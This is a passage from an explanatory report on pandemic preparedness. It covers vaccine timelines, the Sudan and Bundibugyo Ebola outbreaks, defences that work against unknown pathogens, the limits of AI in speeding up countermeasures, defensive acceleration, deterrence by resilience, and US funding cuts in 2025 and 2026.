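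An outbreak can also keep growing after a vaccine is authorised, since the body takes 14 to 21 days to develop a full immune response. If most people received a dose 60 days after authorisation and were protected two weeks later, cases that doubled every ten days would grow another 170-fold in the meantime. A plan that stops at day 100 would not cover this growth.

A faster vaccine would still save many lives. Imperial College London's *Imperial modelling shows 100 Days Mission could have saved 8 million lives* estimates the effect of having a COVID-19 vaccine ready in 100 days. The essayist aghuff, in *The Defender's Advantage*, would discount the 8 million figure heavily because the model assumes that vaccines keep blocking transmission, whereas the real ones became less effective as the virus changed. Even a tenth of that figure would be 800,000 lives.

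### Two Ebola outbreaks

Recent outbreaks of Ebola disease show how much preparation matters. On 30 January 2025 Uganda announced an outbreak of Sudan virus, one of several viruses that cause the disease. No licensed vaccine existed for this virus, but researchers began a trial of an experimental one four days later. Global Health NOW's *Launching a Vaccine Trial During an Ebola Outbreak* (2025) attributes this speed to careful planning and supplies that were already in place. Uganda declared the outbreak over on 26 April after 14 cases and four deaths, according to the vaccine's developer, IAVI (2025). The vaccine may not have contributed much to ending the outbreak, since health workers were also tracing and isolating cases.

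The 2026 outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo has gone far worse. Its cause is Bundibugyo virus, which is related to Sudan virus but had no vaccine ready to test. Lurie and Kelland (2026) report in *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* that officials declared an international emergency 12 days after the first report to the WHO, compared with 138 days in the West African epidemic of 2014. Volunteers received the first doses of experimental vaccines 80 days after the first reported case.

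By 30 November the Democratic Republic of the Congo had confirmed over 12,100 cases of Bundibugyo ebolavirus and nearly 6,000 deaths, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). That day, researchers began to test whether a vaccine designed for this virus prevents disease. They had been testing a vaccine designed for a related virus since October.

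CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026) gives the total on 13 September as more than 7,200 cases, so cases had recently been doubling about every 100 days. A late vaccine can still prevent many deaths in an outbreak growing that slowly. An airborne virus with a doubling time of five days would leave far less time, even if everyone responded as quickly.

CEPI and its partners are trying to avoid a further delay between the trials and general use. CEPI's *Roadmap to accelerate access to Bundibugyo virus vaccines published* (2026) recommends planning approval, financing and delivery while research is under way. It also lists legal liability among the problems to settle, because manufacturers may not ship a new vaccine until someone agrees to cover injury claims.

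### Defences that work against unknown pathogens

People can use masks and clean air from the first day of an outbreak because these measures, unlike vaccines and many drugs, do not depend on knowing what the pathogen is.

| Defence | What defenders must know | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | The pathogen, and which part of it the immune system should attack | Months of testing, and the pathogen can change |
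| Many drugs | The pathogen, and how to block it | May fail against an altered strain |
| Masks and respirators | That the disease spreads through the air | People must wear them properly |
| Ventilation and air filters | The same | Little help at close range |
| Germicidal light | The same | Works only where someone has installed lamps |
| Sequencing of wastewater | Nothing in advance, if it reads all the genetic material | Gives a warning but protects nobody by itself |

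Defences that do not depend on the pathogen become more valuable if AI widens the range of threats. Suppose scientists have prototype vaccines for 15 of the 20 viruses an attacker might use. An attacker who picks a virus at random will pick one with a prototype vaccine three times in four, but one who knows which vaccines exist will choose from the other five. That knowledge does not help an attacker get around an air filter, which captures particles carrying an engineered virus as well as those carrying a natural one.

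How well masks protect people depends on the type of mask and how people use it. An N95 respirator, a close-fitting mask, must filter out at least 95 per cent of fine particles in a standard test. Protection in daily life is much lower. Jason Abaluck and colleagues ran a trial in 600 villages in Bangladesh during the COVID-19 pandemic. They found 11 per cent fewer symptomatic infections in the villages where they promoted surgical masks. Only about 42 per cent of people in the villages with mask promotion wore masks properly.

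Three independent measures that each cut transmission by 11 per cent would together cut it by about 29 per cent, enough to lengthen the doubling time in the example above from five days to ten. However, the number of infections in a trial is only a rough guide to transmission, and measures that protect people in the same places may overlap.

Ventilation dilutes the virus in a room. If the air mixes well, raising the supply of clean air from two room volumes an hour to six cuts the amount of virus people breathe by two-thirds. Germicidal ultraviolet light inactivates the pathogen. In the early 1940s, classrooms in Philadelphia with ultraviolet lamps had far less measles than those without. Later school trials found little benefit, probably because children also caught measles on buses and elsewhere. More recently, Ewan Eadie and colleagues tested far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that barely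 penetrates skin, and cut the airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by about 98 per cent. This result is good evidence that the lamps work in a room, but not that they would slow an epidemic in a city.

Respirators are the closest to ready, because factories already make them. In an invented example, buying 20 million reusable respirators at $50 each for health workers, power-plant staff and others who cannot stay at home would cost $1 billion. That is about the price of one complex vaccine in RAND's comparison, and the respirators would work against any airborne agent. Better ventilation costs more because workers have to alter buildings one at a time, but it also reduces colds and flu every winter. Far-UVC needs longer safety studies and trials in ordinary buildings before governments could rely on it. None of these measures would do much against Ebola, which spreads mainly through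 contact with body fluids.

Wastewater sequencing could allow all the other defences to start sooner. If a system detects a new virus once one in 1,000 people in a city of a million has caught it, and cases double every five days, the alarm comes about 50 days after the first infection. A system ten times as sensitive would detect the virus at a tenth as many cases, about 17 days earlier.

An American programme that samples air travellers and aircraft wastewater has shown that early warning is possible. aghuff reports that the programme published the first two detections of a new flu variant seven days before anyone else. Acting seven days earlier would cut cases by a factor of 2.6 at the same growth rate. But flu is a familiar virus, so the result is weaker evidence that the programme would detect an entirely new pathogen.

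### What AI can and cannot speed up

AI can help most with steps that consist of handling information. It can look for unusual patterns in health records, suggest vaccine designs and choose trial sites where cases are likely to rise. In 2020 Pfizer used automated checks to prepare its trial data for analysis within 22 hours of the last entries, work that usually takes three to six weeks.

However, designing a vaccine was already quick. If AI had halved the time before Moderna's first human dose, the vaccine would have been ready in about 310 days instead of 342, a reduction of only 9 per cent. In the 100-day plan, design takes two days, so doing it instantly would save 2 per cent of the time.

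Several later steps depend on people's bodies and behaviour. Trial volunteers need time to develop an immune response and show any side effects. A full trial also has to wait until enough people catch the disease, so slowing an outbreak can delay the vaccine. AstraZeneca ran late-stage trials in Brazil and South Africa because the northern hemisphere had too few cases at the time. AI might help find early signs in the blood that predict protection, but CEPI considers gaps in the understanding of immunity a bigger obstacle than computing. Factories must still make and check the doses, and health workers must persuade people to take them.

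AI may also help attackers more than defenders at the design stage. *The U.S. Cannot Prevent Every AI Biothreat—But It Can Outpace Them* (Feldman and Feldman, 2025) points out that a protein used as a treatment must bind to the right target, be safe and be practical to manufacture, and that most AI designs fail at least one of these tests. Data on which treatments are toxic or fail in patients are often private or scattered, while viral sequences are public.

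Feldman and Feldman nonetheless think speed is the only workable defence, because nobody can reliably tell from a protein's sequence whether it is dangerous. They want countermeasures designed in days and made in weeks, with factories on standby and regular national exercises. Those investments would be useful, but prevention is still worth pursuing because, as they explain, cures are harder to design. Controls on DNA or models could also delay an attack, which would leave more time to build the factories.

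### Defensive acceleration and its critics

Defensive acceleration is the policy of developing protective technology faster than the threats it must meet. Moulange divides it into three tasks: choosing an area that matters to security, developing its defence-favouring technologies before its other ones, and making sure that defenders benefit. People most often neglect the third. For example, a scientist may publish an AI model that could speed up vaccine design but protects nobody, because the scientist never asked whether vaccine developers needed it or whether it was better than their current software.

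Moulange would give defenders early prototypes and measure how much the tools improve their work. Researchers have run controlled trials of how much AI helps beginners in the laboratory, and they could run similar trials with scientists who develop countermeasures. Commercial incentives can also stop a useful technology from reaching patients. In Moulange's example, GlaxoSmithKline spent 24 years developing a tuberculosis vaccine, then largely set it aside for a shingles vaccine that used the same technology.

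The most optimistic case comes from aghuff, who argues that general tools such as mRNA vaccines and disease monitoring let defenders move faster than attackers can. An attacker has to carry out every step of a plot in secret, while a defender can reuse the same factory against each new threat. The essay anticipates the objection that this is naively optimistic because attackers benefit from the same advances, and replies that defenders keep their advantage only if governments fund and regulate the technology well.

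That is a large concession, since an underfunded defence has no such advantage. The claim about speed also leaves out the time a pathogen spreads before anyone notices it and defenders begin to respond. If cases doubled every five days, a vaccine developed in 100 days would come too late to contain the outbreak by itself, even though no vaccine has ever been developed that quickly.

The critics' objection is strongest for tools that help both sides, such as protein design, and much weaker for respirators and air filters, which help attackers very little. Moulange also counts microbial forensics, which traces an engineered agent to the laboratory that made it, among the technologies that clearly favour defence. For harder cases, Moulange recommends a test from RAND's Jason Matheny, who would ask, before funding a technology, how long a rival state or a group like al-Qaeda would need to turn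 it into a weapon.

### Whom resilience would deter

Defences can also discourage an attack. The older forms of deterrence are punishment and denial, which means stopping an enemy from getting a weapon or achieving anything with it. The Belfer Center considers both insufficient for biological weapons because investigators may be unable to prove who was responsible, and because terrorists and reckless governments may accept the risk of retaliation. It proposes "deterrence by resilience", which means limiting an attack's harm and recovering so quickly that attacking no longer seems worthwhile.

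The prospect of a fast medical response should work best as a deterrent against a state that wants a military advantage. Coller (2026), in *Defending Against the Next Bioweapon*, argues that attackers could once count on months before a new treatment appeared, and that mRNA makes this period shorter and harder to predict. But an army planning a surprise invasion may need its enemy's troops to be ill for only a few weeks. A vaccine that took 100 days would arrive too late to disrupt that plan, while respirators already on ships and bases might disrupt it. Coller also accepts that detecting an attack and treating troops in a war zone are harder than designing the vaccine.

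Resilience would do little to deter an apocalyptic cult, and someone who mainly wants publicity could succeed with very few casualties, as the 2001 anthrax letters did. A scientist with a career to lose may worry more about being traced than about how quickly the victims recover. Good defences are still worth having because they reduce deaths, whether or not they prevent the attack.

The Belfer Center's practical proposals would help in natural outbreaks too. They include a nationwide monitoring system with a dedicated fund, and an authority that could start clinical trials quickly in an emergency. Companies would also promise laboratories, computing power and factory capacity in advance, much as American airlines commit aircraft to the military for use in a crisis.

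### Preparedness in 2026

In January 2026 the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat called the 100-day target "not yet achievable in many areas". Only three vaccine candidates for its priority diseases had moved to a later stage of testing since the previous assessment, and the supply of new drugs was especially limited. The secretariat is due to close in March 2027, so another body will have to take over tracking progress.

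Research funding was already falling before the American cuts of 2025. In the 2024 financial year, spending on research fell by 18 per cent for COVID-19 and by 29 per cent for other priority diseases. The United States was the largest funder for all but three of the diseases, so its decisions affect preparations worldwide. It has since closed a programme to develop better COVID-19 vaccines and a network of centres developing antiviral drugs.

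The most disputed cut came in August 2025, when the US Department of Health and Human Services ended 22 mRNA vaccine projects. Officials put their value at nearly $500 million, though the secretariat thinks this was probably the most the contracts could have paid. The department said it ended them because mRNA "poses more risk than benefits for these respiratory viruses".

Some evidence supports that reason. aghuff cites American data in which the vaccines' protection of children and adolescents against hospitalisation fell from 52 per cent in the first four months to 19 per cent after a year. American regulators had also strengthened a warning about heart inflammation, which affected about 27 in every million doses given to males aged 12 to 24. But these are weak grounds for ending work on a platform that scientists could also use against more stable viruses. Waning protection also matters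 less in an emergency, when a few months of immunity could prevent many infections.

Critics of the decision include Madad, in *Why Defunding mRNA Vaccine Research Is a Catastrophic Mistake*, and Coller, who has a commercial interest in RNA medicine. Coller argues that the cuts removed research and trained staff that military programmes depend on, and that China now accounts for 46 per cent of the mRNA vaccines in clinical trials. Some American work continues. BioPharma Dive's *Vaccine development* reports that a Food and Drug Administration advisory panel unanimously supported Moderna's flu vaccine.

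Local health services, which would have to detect an outbreak and deliver the vaccines, have lost money too. Pandemic funding for states and localities has fallen by about $11.4 billion since the start of 2025, according to Abramsky (2026) in *Experts Sound the Alarm*. Reports conflict on whether federal money for wastewater monitoring will continue. CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website* describes a similar change of priorities at the main American institute for infectious disease research.

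In July 2026, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) made AI the sixteenth technology priority in the commission's plan for preventing pandemics. The commission, a privately funded group of former senior officials, says the United States has "woefully underinvested" in the ability to test models for biological risk. It wants AI used to monitor disease in people, animals and plants, to develop countermeasures and to trace engineered agents. It also wants the necessary datasets, test facilities and experts in place before a crisis, with government scientists able to use the best commercial models. These are sensible priorities, but the brief gives no costs or deadlines, so Congress would have to set both before anyone could tell whether the work was on schedule.
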